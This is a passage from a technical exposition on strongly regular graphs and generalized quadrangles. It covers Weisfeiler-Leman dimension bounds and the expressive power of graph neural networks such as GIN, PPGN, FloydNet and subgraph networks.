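For the last row with q = 5, take two non-adjacent points u and v. They have 26 common neighbours, and 756 − 2 × 130 + 26 − 2 = 520 other points are adjacent to neither. For each such point w, let c(w) be the number of centres of the triad {u, v, w}. Each common neighbour of u and v lies on 26 lines, two of which contain u or v. The other 24 lines contain 120 more points, all adjacent to neither u nor v. The numbers c(w) therefore add up to 26 × 120 = 3,120, so their average is 3,120 / 520 = 6.

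The same kind of count shows that c(w) always equals this average. No two common neighbours of u and v are adjacent, so any two of them have 26 common neighbours, namely u, v and 24 of the 520 points. The products c(w)(c(w) − 1) therefore add up to 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600. This equals 520 × 6 × 5, so the squared differences (c(w) − 6)² add up to 0, and every triad has exactly six centres. More generally, D. G. Higman proved in 1971 that in a quadrangle of order (s, t) with s greater than 1, t is at most s², and equality holds exactly when every triad has s + 1 centres.

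4-WL therefore fails on the point graphs of any two non-isomorphic quadrangles of the same order (q, q²). For q = 2 and q = 3 there is only one quadrangle, but for q = 5 there are at least two. The classical one comes from the zeros of a quadratic form in six variables, and its symmetries move any point to any other. *Strongly regular graphs with the 7-vertex condition* describes another, built from five matrices that correspond to the quadratic forms

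f_t(x, y) = tx² + 3t²xy + 3t³y², for t = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 modulo 5.

By a construction of Kantor and Payne, such forms give a quadrangle if the difference of any two is zero only at x = y = 0. Here

f_t − f_r = (t − r)( x² + 3(t + r)xy + 3(t² + tr + r²)y² ).

The expression in the second bracket has discriminant −3(t − r)², which is 2(t − r)² modulo 5. Since 2 is not a square modulo 5, the difference has no other zeros. The construction gives a quadrangle of order (25, 5), and exchanging its points and lines gives one of order (5, 25). Geometers call the result a Fisher-Thas-Walker quadrangle.

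Pech (2014) reports in *On Highly Regular Strongly Regular Graphs* that the symmetries of a non-classical quadrangle of order (5, 25) do not map every point to every other point. In the quadrangle's point graph, the 625 non-neighbours of a vertex form one of two non-isomorphic graphs, depending on the vertex, and both are srg(625, 104, 3, 20).

Chen, Ren and Ponomarenko (2023) prove in *On the Weisfeiler algorithm of depth-1 stabilization* that 3-FWL has the same power as a procedure that uses only 2-FWL, which helps explain why 3-FWL does not detect this difference between vertices. The procedure gives one vertex its own colour, runs 2-FWL, and repeats this for every vertex. It then recolours each pair by all the colours the pair received and runs 2-FWL again. In the 756-vertex graphs, the neighbours of any vertex form 26 separate complete graphs on five vertices, and the non-neighbours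 form an srg(625, 104, 3, 20). 2-FWL detects only the parameters of these parts, which are the same for every vertex.

Van Dam and Guo cite a theorem by Cameron, Goethals and Seidel that every strongly regular graph with the parameters of a generalized quadrangle of order (q, q²) is the point graph of such a quadrangle. Because 4-WL fails to separate these point graphs, it cannot separate any two graphs with parameters srg(756, 130, 4, 26).

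4-FWL does separate the classical quadrangle from the Fisher-Thas-Walker one. The complete bipartite graph K₄,₄ has two groups of four vertices and all 16 edges between the groups. According to *Strongly regular graphs with the 7-vertex condition*, the edges of the Fisher-Thas-Walker graph do not all lie in the same number of copies of K₄,₄. In the classical graph, symmetry makes this number the same for every edge. K₄,₄ has treewidth 4, since each bag can hold one whole group and one vertex of the other. Merging vertices within a group only gives smaller complete bipartite graphs, so 4-FWL can count the copies that contain an edge.

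### The t-vertex condition

Combinatorialists have measured how regular these graphs are with the t-vertex condition, which Hestenes and Higman introduced in 1971. The condition uses patterns with at most t vertices, two of them marked. A graph satisfies it if, for every such pattern, the number of copies with the marked vertices at u and v depends only on whether u and v are equal, adjacent or non-adjacent. The 2-vertex condition means the graph is regular, and the 3-vertex condition means it is strongly regular.

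A strongly regular graph satisfies the 4-vertex condition if the number of edges among the common neighbours of two vertices depends only on whether the two vertices are adjacent. The Shrikhande graph fails this condition because the two common neighbours of a non-adjacent pair are only sometimes adjacent. Every 3-isoregular graph satisfies the condition, but the converse is false. 3-isoregularity fixes the number of common neighbours for each type of triple, whereas the 4-vertex condition fixes only an average of that number over the triples that contain a given pair.

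Rank 3 graphs satisfy the condition for every t because their symmetries can move any vertex to any other, any ordered adjacent pair to any other such pair, and any ordered non-adjacent pair to any other such pair. The table lists graphs that are not rank 3 but satisfy the condition for some larger t.

| Graph | Vertices | Largest t for which the condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| Shrikhande graph | 16 | 3 |
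| point graph of the quadrangle of order (5, 3) | 96 | 5 |
| a graph by Ivanov with parameters srg(256, 120, 56, 56) | 256 | at least 5 |
| point graph of the Fisher-Thas-Walker quadrangle of order (5, 25) | 756 | 7 |

*Strongly regular graphs with the 7-vertex condition* proves that the point graphs of all quadrangles of order (q, q²) satisfy the condition for t = 7. The proof uses 3-isoregularity to rule out most patterns. If an unmarked vertex z has at most three neighbours in the pattern, we can count the pattern without z, then use the 3-isoregularity constants to count the ways to add z. This leaves only patterns in which every unmarked vertex has at least four neighbours. Many of those contain four vertices joined by all edges but one, which never occur in a quadrangle. With up to seven vertices, the axioms of a quadrangle determine the counts for all remaining patterns. With eight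 vertices, K₄,₄ also remains, and its count can vary. Pech strengthens the result from two marked vertices to three.

The t-vertex condition compares pairs of vertices within a single graph, so it does not measure how hard two graphs are to separate. The point graphs of W(3) and Q(4, 3) are both rank 3 and therefore satisfy the condition for every t, but 3-FWL separates them in one round. *Strongly regular graphs satisfying the 4-vertex condition* (2021) proves that at least ⌊v^{1/6}⌋! strongly regular graphs with at most v vertices satisfy the 4-vertex condition. For v = 1,000,000, this lower bound is 10!, or more than 3.6 million graphs.

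M. Klin conjectured that, for some t, only rank 3 graphs satisfy the t-vertex condition. The Fisher-Thas-Walker graph shows that t would have to be at least 8. Checking the condition takes polynomial time for any fixed t, so a proof of the conjecture would give a fast way to recognise rank 3 graphs without computing their symmetries.

### Where isoregular examples end

Isoregularity cannot produce two non-isomorphic graphs that 5-FWL or a higher level fails to separate. Cameron proved that every 5-isoregular graph is homogeneous, meaning that any isomorphism between two of its induced subgraphs extends to a symmetry of the whole graph. The only finite homogeneous graphs are disjoint unions of complete graphs of equal size, the complements of these unions, the pentagon and the 3×3 rook's graph. The parameters determine each of these graphs, so two non-isomorphic 5-isoregular graphs cannot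 have the same parameters.

The remaining test is 4-FWL. Kutnar and colleagues call the McLaughlin graph, an srg(275, 112, 30, 56), the only known 4-isoregular graph that is not homogeneous, but the Schläfli graph on 27 vertices is another. *Strongly regular graphs with the 7-vertex condition* lists the parameters of both graphs in one series of possible parameters, and later work on spherical designs ruled out infinitely many members of that series. The McLaughlin and Schläfli graphs are each the only graph with their parameters, so neither belongs to a pair that 4-FWL cannot separate.

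Douglas writes that the theorem on 5-isoregular graphs led people to hope that some small fixed level might separate all graphs, until the Cai-Fürer-Immerman graphs showed that none does. A test can also refine its starting colours and still fail to separate two graphs. Chen and colleagues prove that 3-FWL cannot separate the incidence graphs of two projective planes of the same order. The vertices of such a graph are the plane's points and lines, and each point is adjacent to the lines that contain it. Non-isomorphic planes first occur at order 9, where the incidence graphs have 182 vertices. These graphs are not strongly regular, and even 2-FWL splits their non-adjacent pairs, since two points have a common neighbour but a point and a line do not.

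### Upper bounds from fixing vertices

The WL dimension of a graph is the smallest k for which k-FWL identifies it. G, H and both 756-vertex graphs therefore have dimension at least 4. Most upper bounds come from fixing (or individualizing) a few vertices, which means giving each one its own colour. The base number b is the smallest number of vertices we must fix for 2-FWL to give every vertex a different colour, and the dimension is at most b + 2.

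This follows from the pebble game, in which Spoiler has b + 3 pairs of pebbles on level b + 2. Spoiler places b pairs on the vertices to be fixed and plays the 2-FWL game with the other three. If Duplicator survives, the colours in the two graphs match. Each vertex has its own colour, so this gives a one-to-one map between the graphs. The map is an isomorphism because the colours of pairs record adjacency. If colour refinement alone is enough after b vertices are fixed, the same argument gives level b + 1.

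In each of the 15 graphs with parameters srg(25, 12, 5, 6), any two vertices have exactly 12 others that are adjacent to one but not the other. A set of six vertices fails to distinguish a given pair only if all six come from the 11 vertices outside the pair and these 12. This happens for 462 of the 177,100 possible sets. There are 300 pairs, so at most 300 × 462 = 138,600 sets fail for some pair, and at least one set distinguishes every pair. Each of the 15 graphs therefore has Weisfeiler-Leman dimension at most 7.

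These graphs are conference graphs, the strongly regular graphs with d = (n − 1)/2. In each, about half of the vertices distinguish any given pair, so a number of vertices proportional to log n is enough to distinguish every pair. Babai proved this result in 1980, and Levet (2023) uses it in *On the Complexity of Identifying Strongly Regular Graphs*.

Latin square graphs also have at most logarithmic dimension. A Latin square of order m is an m × m table in which each of m symbols occurs once in every row and every column. The vertices of its graph are the m² cells, and two cells are adjacent if they share a row, a column or a symbol. The Latin squares of order 4 give the complements of the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph. Fixing some cells determines others, such as the cell in the row of one and the column of another. The determined cells form a smaller Latin square, and any larger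 Latin square that contains it has at least twice its order. Fixing a cell outside the smaller square therefore at least doubles the order, so about log₂ m fixed cells are enough to determine the whole table.

For some families, the bound is constant. Ponomarenko (2025), in *The Automorphism Groups and Identification of Some Generalized Paley Graphs*, proves this for graphs whose vertices are the elements of a finite field, with two elements adjacent when their difference is a non-zero e-th power. For each fixed e, the WL dimension is at most 5 once the field is large enough. In the proof, fixing the vertex 0 and two of its neighbours gives every neighbour of 0 its own colour. Any two of the remaining vertices are adjacent to different sets of those neighbours, so they also get different colours. The base number is therefore at most 3, and the dimension is at most 3 + 2.

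Some of these graphs, the Van Lint-Schrijver graphs, are strongly regular. The large ones have Weisfeiler-Leman dimension between 3 and 5. The dimension is at least 3 because other strongly regular graphs have the same parameters, so 2-FWL cannot identify them. Ponomarenko leaves the exact value open.

In 2002, Fon-Der-Flaass published a method for constructing strongly regular graphs that combines copies of a geometric design and leaves many free choices. For infinitely many n, 4-FWL identifies at least n^{c·n^{2/3}} of the resulting n-vertex graphs with the same parameters, where c is a positive constant. These graphs therefore have Weisfeiler-Leman dimension at most 4, but they are a vanishing share of the family. It is not known whether some constant bounds the dimension of almost all graphs in the family. A more general version of the method also produces graphs of the Cai-Fürer-Immerman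 type, whose dimension is unbounded, but these need not be strongly regular.

For strongly regular graphs in general, the bounds on the dimension grow with n. Babai showed that fixing on the order of (n/d) log n vertices is enough when d < n/2. Since d is at least √(n − 1) in a connected graph, this is at most of order √n log n. Trying every choice of these vertices takes time exp(O(√n log² n)). Spielman lowered the time for testing isomorphism to exp(O(n^{1/3} log² n)) in 1996, and Babai, Chen, Sun, Teng and Wilmes lowered it to exp(n^{1/5}) in 2013, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Babai's later algorithm for all graphs is faster still, but it also uses group theory, and a running time bounds the dimension only if the algorithm does nothing except fix vertices and refine colours.

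The base number can be much larger than the dimension, so a large base number is not evidence of a large dimension. Swapping two rows of the m×m rook's graph is a symmetry, so the fixed cells must lie in at least m − 1 different rows. For the 6×6 graph, the base number is therefore at least 5, and the rule cannot give a bound below 7. But this graph is the only one with its parameters, so its dimension is 2.

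These results do not settle whether a single constant bounds the dimension of every strongly regular graph, and the question appears to be open. The pairs with 256 and 756 vertices show only that such a constant would have to be at least 4, which corresponds to 5-WL in the machine-learning numbering.

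## Which networks match which level

Placing a network at a level of the hierarchy takes two proofs. An upper bound shows that the network gives equal outputs on any two graphs that level's test cannot separate, whatever the network's weights. A lower bound shows that for any two graphs the test separates, some weights give different outputs. Some of the networks below have only an upper bound.

### Message passing and colour refinement

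Message-passing networks can distinguish only the pairs of graphs that 1-WL distinguishes, and with a suitable architecture and weights they can distinguish all of those pairs. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, and Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, independently proved both results.

For the upper bound, we show by induction that two vertices with the same colour after t rounds have the same state after t layers. This holds at the start if vertices with the same label start with the same state. Suppose it holds after t rounds, and let u and v share a colour after round t + 1. HASH gives different inputs different colours, so u and v already shared a colour after round t, and their neighbours had the same multiset of colours. Then u and v have the same state after t layers, and their neighbours have the same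 multiset of states, so agg and comb return the same result for both. If 1-WL cannot separate two graphs, every state occurs equally often in both, so pooling gives the same output.

The induction fails at its first step if every vertex starts with its own number or a random state. Grohe notes that networks with random initial states can express every function that takes the same value on isomorphic graphs. According to Balcilar and colleagues, such networks need very large training sets and converge slowly.

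The lower bound holds only if the aggregation function returns different vectors for different multisets. Averaging does not, because if all vertices start with the same state, the average over a vertex's neighbours is that state, however many neighbours it has. A network that averages therefore cannot distinguish a path of three vertices from a triangle, which 1-WL separates by degree. Taking the maximum fails in the same way.

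Sums can keep the whole multiset. Suppose that no vertex has more than nine neighbours, and let a neighbour of colour i contribute 10ⁱ to the sum. A sum of 203 then means three neighbours of colour 0 and two of colour 2. Xu and colleagues built the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) on this idea. Its update is

new state of v = MLP( (1 + ε) · state of v + sum of the neighbours' states ).

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small, ordinary neural network that can learn to recode each colour as a suitable number. If ε is irrational and the codes are whole numbers, the total also determines the vertex's own colour. With enough layers and a final pooling step that also keeps the whole multiset, GIN can separate any two graphs that 1-WL separates.

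Xu and colleagues assume that the set of possible vertex features is countable. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) points out that an MLP may be unable to distinguish all multisets when there are infinitely many possible features.

### States on sets of vertices

Morris and colleagues also proposed networks based on higher levels, called k-GNNs. To save memory, these store a state for each set of k vertices instead of each ordered k-tuple. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the update as

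h(S) ← σ( W₁h(S) + Σ W₂h(T) ),

where the sum runs over all sets T that differ from S in one vertex, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. The test on ordered triples collects separate colours for replacing the first, second and third vertex. The set-based update adds all the replacements together.

With k = 3, this network fails on co-parametric strongly regular graphs. Replacing one vertex of {u, v, w} leaves a pair and adds a new vertex x. The number of choices of x that give a set with a certain number of edges depends only on the parameters and on whether the remaining pair is adjacent. Three-vertex sets with the same number of edges therefore always have the same state, whether they are in the same graph or in different ones. For example, in both the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, a triangle differs in one vertex from 39 other sets, of which 3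 are triangles, 18 have two edges and 18 have one.

Morris and colleagues also define a local version, in which T counts only if the removed and added vertices are adjacent. On sets of three, this version separates the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph, which 3-WL on ordered triples cannot do. Suppose replacing w with x turns the triangle {u, v, w} into another triangle {u, v, x}. If x is adjacent to w, then x is adjacent to all three vertices of {u, v, w}. Every triangle of the rook's graph has three such neighbouring triangles, and no triangle of the Shrikhande graph has any.

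*Weisfeiler and Leman go sparse* (2019) describes the local set-based version as provably weaker than the tuple-based algorithm. This claim makes sense for the paper's own test on ordered tuples, which also restricts replacements to neighbours, but the running pair of graphs shows that it cannot be true of plain 3-WL.

### Matrix multiplication as joint replacement

*Provably Powerful Graph Networks* (2019) introduced the PPGN, which stores a state for each ordered pair of vertices. These states form several n × n matrices, called channels. The input channels hold the adjacency matrix, the identity matrix and any vertex features. Each block takes an input B and applies three MLPs, m₁, m₂ and m₃, to every pair separately. It then multiplies the matching channels of m₁(B) and m₂(B) as matrices and appends the products to m₃(B).

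The entry of such a product at (u, v) is

Σ_w m₁(B)(u, w) · m₂(B)(w, v).

Each term combines the states of (u, w) and (w, v) for the same vertex w, as the joint replacement of 2-FWL does. A block can reproduce a full round of the test. If one channel of m₁(B) is 1 on red pairs and 0 elsewhere, and the matching channel of m₂(B) is 1 on blue pairs and 0 elsewhere, then entry (u, v) of their product counts the vertices w for which (u, w) is red and (w, v) is blue. One channel for every ordered pair of colours gives the whole multiset that 2-FWL collects.

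For any two graphs that 3-WL separates, some PPGN therefore gives different outputs. A block uses only information that 2-FWL collects, so no PPGN separates more pairs than 3-WL. A network with separate replacement would sum the entries (u, w) and the entries (w, v) separately. It would compute the row and column sums of its matrices but not their products, so it would only match 2-WL.

### Why no PPGN separates co-parametric graphs

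The upper bound on PPGN's expressive power implies that it cannot distinguish strongly regular graphs with the same parameters. This also follows directly from the form of its matrices. On an unlabelled strongly regular graph, every channel in every block has the form αI + βA + γJ, with coefficients that depend only on the weights and the graph's four parameters.

The input channels are linear combinations of I, A and J. Applying an MLP to each entry preserves this form, because the channels take only three combinations of values, one each for equal, adjacent and non-adjacent pairs. If the MLP returns x, y and z for these, the new channel is (x − z)I + (y − z)A + zJ.

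Matrix multiplication preserves the form as well. The identity for A² and the rules AJ = JA = dJ and J² = nJ give the product of αI + βA + γJ and α′I + β′A + γ′J these coefficients:

| Matrix | Coefficient in the product |
|---|---|
| I | αα′ + (d − μ)ββ′ |
| A | αβ′ + βα′ + (λ − μ)ββ′ |
| J | αγ′ + γα′ + d(βγ′ + γβ′) + nγγ′ + μββ′ |

The coefficients of each channel αI + βA + γJ depend on the graph only through n, d, λ and μ. The final step sums the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of each channel separately, giving n(α + γ) and ndβ + n(n − 1)γ, which depend on the same four parameters. A PPGN of any width and depth therefore gives the same output for all 15 graphs with parameters srg(25, 12, 5, 6), before and after training. Subgraph networks use the fact that marking a single vertex adds a channel that is not a combination of I, A and J.

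### Networks on triples and fourth-order tensors

The same construction on triples gives a network at 4-WL. One layer computes

h(u, v, w) ← m₀( h(u, v, w), Σ_x m₁(h(x, v, w)) ⊙ m₂(h(u, x, w)) ⊙ m₃(h(u, v, x)) ),

where ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* calls the networks of this family k-FGNNs and reports that they have the same power as k-FWL, and hence as (k+1)-WL.

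A single layer is enough to distinguish the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph. Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ return 1 for triangles and 0 for all other triples. The sum over x then counts the vertices adjacent to all three corners if (u, v, w) is a triangle, and is 0 otherwise. The total over all triples is 192 for the rook's graph and 0 for the Shrikhande graph.

A network can also reach 4-WL by storing a number for every ordered quadruple of vertices, so its state is a fourth-order tensor. Its layers alternate between linear maps that respect relabelling of the vertices and MLPs that act on each entry. *Provably Powerful Graph Networks* shows that such networks of order k can separate any graphs that k-WL separates. For the running pair, a linear map copies the six adjacencies among four vertices into the entry for that quadruple, and an MLP returns 1 if all six are present. Summing over all quadruples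 again gives 192 for one graph and 0 for the other.

At order 4, these linear maps involve eight indices, four for the input tensor and four for the output, and have one free weight for each way of choosing which indices are equal. That makes 4,140 weights for each pair of input and output channels, compared with 15 for maps between matrices.

### Attention on triples

*FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, January 2026) replaces the sum of products with attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes from the states. The paper defines this attention for tuples of any length k. At k = 3, each vertex x replaces u, v and w in turn, which gives three tuples. The network adds linear transforms of their states to form a key for x, and uses a second set of transforms in the same way to form a value. The state of (u, v, w) supplies a query, and the weight of x is proportional to the exponential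 of the inner product of query and key. The layer outputs the weighted average of the values.

The layer does not use separate replacement, even though its keys and values are sums over the three places. The exponential turns the sum in the key into a product of three factors that all belong to the same x.

The running pair of graphs shows the difference. For a triangle (u, v, w), let the query be 1, and let the key and value of x both be the number of triangles among the three new triples.

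| Value of x | Vertices x in the rook's graph | Vertices x in the Shrikhande graph |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 0 | 12 | 10 |

If all vertices had equal weight, the average would be 6/16 in both graphs, and the layer would fail to tell them apart, as 3-WL does. With exponential weights, the averages are about 1.70 and 0.62, so one attention step distinguishes them.

Yu and colleagues prove that, for any order k, the network separates no graphs that k-FWL cannot, so the version on triples cannot go beyond 4-WL. The proof uses the same induction as for message passing and relies on each tuple's initial state depending only on the equalities, adjacencies and given labels within that tuple.

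They do not prove a matching lower bound, and they explain that attention does not count in general. If every x has the same key and value, the average is that value, whether there are ten such vertices or a thousand. But this example compares graphs of different sizes. In two graphs with 16 vertices, every average runs over 16 choices of x, so the example does not settle whether the network matches 3-FWL on graphs of equal size. The version on triples was a proof of concept for one benchmark and lacked the optimised code that Yu and colleagues wrote for pairs.

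### A quantum network on sets of four

In June 2026, Raj and colleagues matched the set-based tests with a quantum circuit. The circuit has one qubit per vertex and keeps exactly j of them in state 1, so each basis state stands for a set of j vertices. A second group of qubits holds the features of each set. A mixing step then passes information between sets that differ in one vertex. They ran all experiments as classical simulations.

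For j from 2 to 4, Raj and colleagues prove that the network matches the set-based test for all weights outside a set of measure zero, given enough layers and a particular classical encoder between layers. The initial features of a set S are the traces of the second, third and fourth powers of the adjacency matrix of the subgraph on S. These three traces identify every graph on up to four vertices, but some different graphs on five vertices have the same traces, so the proof does not extend beyond j = 4.

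At j = 4, the network can separate the running pair without the mixing step, because the initial features already reveal the eight cliques of the rook's graph. At j = 3, no choice of weights separates the two graphs, by the counting argument above for sets of three vertices.

The theorem also covers the point graphs of the quadrangles W(3) and Q(4, 3), which counting cliques is not enough to tell apart. A star here is a triad together with one of its centres. If the triad has m centres, replacing the star's centre gives m − 1 other stars. Replacing an outer point gives 5 other stars for each of the three points, so each star differs in one vertex from 14 + m others. This number is 15 or 18 in W(3), where m is 1 or 4, and 16 in Q(4, 3), where m is 2. The set-based test at j = 4 therefore separates these graphs in one round, and so does the quantum network for almost all weights.

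The next table compares the networks on a graph with 16 vertices.

| Network | States stored | Proved level | Separates the running pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 16 | 1-WL | no |
| 3-GNN, all replacements | 560 | at most set-based 3-WL | no |
| 3-GNN, local replacements | 560 | at most local set-based 3-WL | yes |
| PPGN | 256 | 3-WL | no |
| 3-FGNN | 4,096 | 4-WL | yes |
| fourth-order tensors | 65,536 | at least 4-WL | yes |
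| FloydNet on triples | 4,096 | at most 4-WL | yes |
| quantum network, j = 4 | 1,820 | set-based 4-WL | yes |

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

Upper bounds hold for every choice of weights, so training cannot overcome them. Most lower bounds guarantee only that suitable weights exist. The PPGN theorem even allows a different network for each pair of graphs, and it does not cover how to learn the weights from data.

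The theorem of Raj and colleagues is stronger because it covers almost all weights. Its proof treats the difference between two states as a function of the weights that has a power series around every point. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of measure zero. But a nonzero difference may still be too small for a computer to represent.

Raj and colleagues trained PPGNs to distinguish two 9-cycles from an 18-cycle, which 2-FWL separates in its third round. Each PPGN block performs at most one round of 2-FWL, so networks with one or two blocks could not separate the graphs, and they stayed at chance level in all 15 training runs.

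They then tested 81 networks with random weights and 1, 4 or 16 blocks. Every network's outputs for the two graphs agreed to within 10⁻¹⁵, including those of the 54 networks that had enough blocks. Of the same 81 networks, 54 separated the 6-cycle from two triangles.

The theorem guarantees that some PPGN separates the two graphs, although Raj and colleagues attribute the result to the architecture. The experiment shows only that random weights can leave the outputs so close that training has no usable signal to start from. Xu and colleagues had already left open how close the states of different vertices are in a trained network.

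### Separating graphs and computing functions

A network must separate two graphs to correctly compute a property that differs between them, such as the number of colours each needs. The complement of the rook's graph needs four colours, and the complement of the Shrikhande graph needs six. These complements are strongly regular with the same parameters, so a PPGN must predict the same number for both, and its error on at least one of them is 1 or more.

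In the other direction, if a family of networks can separate every pair of non-isomorphic graphs in a finite collection, a final MLP can assign each of these graphs any desired value. This is why Balcilar and colleagues call a model that separates all non-isomorphic graphs a universal approximator. *Hyperdimensional Representation Learning for Node Classification and Link Prediction* (2024) also cites work that proves the two notions equivalent. The equivalence concerns what weights can represent, so a network that fits the values 4 and 6 on the two complements may have learned nothing about colouring other graphs.

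The power a network needs therefore depends on the function it must compute. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs to Solve Linear SDPs* (Qian and Morris, 2026) adapts 1-WL, 2-WL and 2-FWL to semidefinite programs, where the goal is to find a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues that minimises a linear function under linear constraints. The 1-WL and 2-WL versions can give the same colour to entries that differ in the optimal matrix, so networks at those levels cannot represent the solution. The 2-FWL version, which uses joint replacement, is enough because it can simulate every step of a standard solver.

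A network that cannot separate strongly regular graphs with the same parameters is still expressive enough for some of these programs. If a program's matrices are combinations of I, A and J with fixed coefficients, the solver produces only combinations of those three matrices when it adds matrices, multiplies them or removes their negative eigenvalues. The coefficients depend only on the program and the four parameters, so the program has the same minimum for the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph.

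## Separating strongly regular graphs without running 4-WL

A network can separate the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph without matching 4-WL on all other graphs. It needs only one fact that it cannot get from pairs of vertices, such as whether the two common neighbours of an edge are adjacent. Several designs compute such a fact without storing a state for every triple. Other designs add features that the parameters of a strongly regular graph already determine, although these features seem to go beyond adjacency. Such features cannot separate two strongly regular graphs with the same parameters.

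### Distances, resistances and eigenvectors

Some networks take the distance between each pair of vertices as an extra input. In a connected strongly regular graph, every distance is 0, 1 or 2, so the distances carry the same information as the starting colours of 2-FWL.

Effective resistance is a finer measure. It treats every edge as a one-ohm resistor, and the resistance between u and v drops when many routes connect them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CLEARMIND*, compute it as

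R(u, v) = L⁺(u, u) + L⁺(v, v) − 2L⁺(u, v),

where L⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the Laplacian L. It reverses L on every vector whose entries add up to 0, and it maps the all-ones vector to 0. On a d-regular graph, L = dI − A. Since L⁺ is a polynomial in L, it is a combination of I, A and J for any strongly regular graph, with coefficients that depend only on the parameters. For both 16-vertex graphs, its entries are 21/128 on the diagonal, 1/128 for adjacent pairs and −3/128 for non-adjacent pairs. The resistance is therefore 5/16 between adjacent vertices and 3/8 between non-adjacent ones, in either graph. The same reasoning covers random-walk probabilities and heat diffusion, which are also functions of A or L.

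*Rethinking the Expressive Power of GNNs via Graph Biconnectivity* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) studies a test in which each vertex collects the colour and distance of every other vertex. The paper proves that this test never separates more graphs than 2-FWL, whether distance is measured by shortest paths or by resistance. On distance-regular graphs, which include all connected strongly regular graphs, it has exactly the power of 2-FWL. With resistance, however, the test finds every cut vertex (a vertex whose removal disconnects part of the graph), which 1-WL cannot do.

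The eigenvalues 4 and 8 of L have multiplicities 6 and 9 in both graphs of the running pair, so each has infinitely many valid sets of eigenvectors, and software returns an arbitrary one. A network that uses these individual eigenvectors may give different outputs for the two graphs, but it may also do so for two copies of the same graph with the vertices reordered. The matrix that projects onto all eigenvectors of one eigenvalue avoids this ambiguity. For the eigenvalue 4, its entries are 3/8 on the diagonal, 1/8 for adjacent pairs and −1/8 for non-adjacent pairs, again in both graphs.

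### Marking one vertex

Subgraph networks replace the input graph with many modified copies, run the same message-passing network on each copy and combine the results. *Equivariant Subgraph Aggregation Networks* describes versions that make each copy by deleting one vertex, deleting one edge, or keeping only the surroundings of one vertex, which may be marked.

Marking a vertex u removes the uniformity that makes colour refinement fail. After one round, the vertices fall into three cells: u, its d neighbours, and its n − 1 − d non-neighbours. The next table shows how many neighbours a vertex in each cell has in every cell, with the values for srg(16, 6, 2, 2).

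| Vertex | Neighbours in {u} | Among the neighbours of u | Among the non-neighbours of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | d = 6 | 0 |
| neighbour of u | 1 | λ = 2 | d − λ − 1 = 3 |
| non-neighbour of u | 0 | μ = 2 | d − μ = 4 |

All vertices in a cell have the same number of neighbours in each cell, so further rounds split nothing. These numbers and the cell sizes depend only on the graph's parameters. Graphs with the same parameters therefore end with the same colours whichever vertex is marked, so marking single vertices cannot separate them. Deleting u instead of marking it gives the same two cells for the remaining vertices, because each neighbour of u loses one edge and the other vertices lose none.

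Marking does improve on plain message passing for strongly regular graphs with different parameters. Plain message passing detects only n and d, whereas the counts in the table also depend on λ and μ.

*Equivariant Subgraph Aggregation Networks* proves the failure for networks that process each copy separately. Letting the copies exchange information does not help. The state of v in the copy that marks u can be treated as a state of the pair (u, v). Suppose this state depends only on whether u and v are equal, adjacent or non-adjacent. The network updates it from the states of v and its neighbours, both in the same copy and in the others. The graph's parameters fix how often each type of pair occurs among these, so the new state also depends only on the type of (u, v).

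Frasca and colleagues proved in 2022 that, on graphs in general, subgraph networks with one copy per vertex and message passing within each copy cannot separate graphs that 3-WL cannot. Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez (2023) start from this result in *Improving Subgraph-GNNs via Edge-Level Ego-Network Encodings*.

With a stronger network in each copy, one mark is enough to separate the running pair. A PPGN can use the mark on u to build a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for every neighbour of u. The matrix DAD then contains only the edges among those neighbours, and the diagonal entries of its cube sum to six times the number of triangles among them. This sum is 12 for the rook's graph, where the neighbours form two triangles, and 0 for the Shrikhande graph, where they form a 6-cycle. But a PPGN stores 256 pair states for each of the 16 copies, or 4,096 in total, as many as 3-FWL.

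### Marking or deleting an edge

Deleting one edge per copy lets ordinary message passing separate the running pair. If a copy lacks the edge uv, the first round distinguishes u and v from the other vertices because they have five neighbours instead of six. The second round splits the other vertices into the two common neighbours of u and v, six vertices adjacent to only one of them, and six adjacent to neither. These numbers are the same for both graphs.

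The third round looks at the neighbours of a common neighbour x of u and v.

| Neighbours of x | Rook's graph | Shrikhande graph |
|---|---|---|
| u and v | 2 | 2 |
| the other common neighbour | 1 | 0 |
| adjacent to one of u and v | 0 | 2 |
| adjacent to neither | 3 | 2 |

The counts differ because the two common neighbours of an edge are adjacent only in the rook's graph. This holds for every edge, so one edge-deleted copy of each graph is enough to tell them apart. Marking u and v has the same effect as deleting the edge that joins them. Using all 48 copies requires 48 × 16 = 768 vertex states, compared with 4,096 for triples.

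Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues compute similar information before training and pass it to an ordinary message-passing network. For each vertex, they take the subgraph formed by the vertex and its neighbours. In both the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, this subgraph has seven vertices and 12 edges, with one vertex of degree 6 and six of degree 3. For each edge, they then take the intersection of its endpoints' subgraphs, which contains the two endpoints and their common neighbours. This intersection has six edges in the rook's graph but five in the Shrikhande graph.

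Marking two vertices does not always separate strongly regular graphs. The state of w in the copy that marks u and v is in effect a state of the triple (u, v, w). In a 3-isoregular graph, the edges within a triple determine how many common neighbors any subset of its vertices has, so the marked copies provide no information beyond those edges. Marking pairs therefore cannot separate the two 256-vertex graphs G and H, and neither can 4-WL.

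The choice of pairs to mark also matters. The quadrangles W(3) and Q(4, 3) differ only in the number of common neighbours of three mutually non-adjacent points. If u and v are adjacent, no such triple contains both. Every vertex then has the same counts as the corresponding vertices in the other graph, so marking or deleting edges does not separate the graphs.

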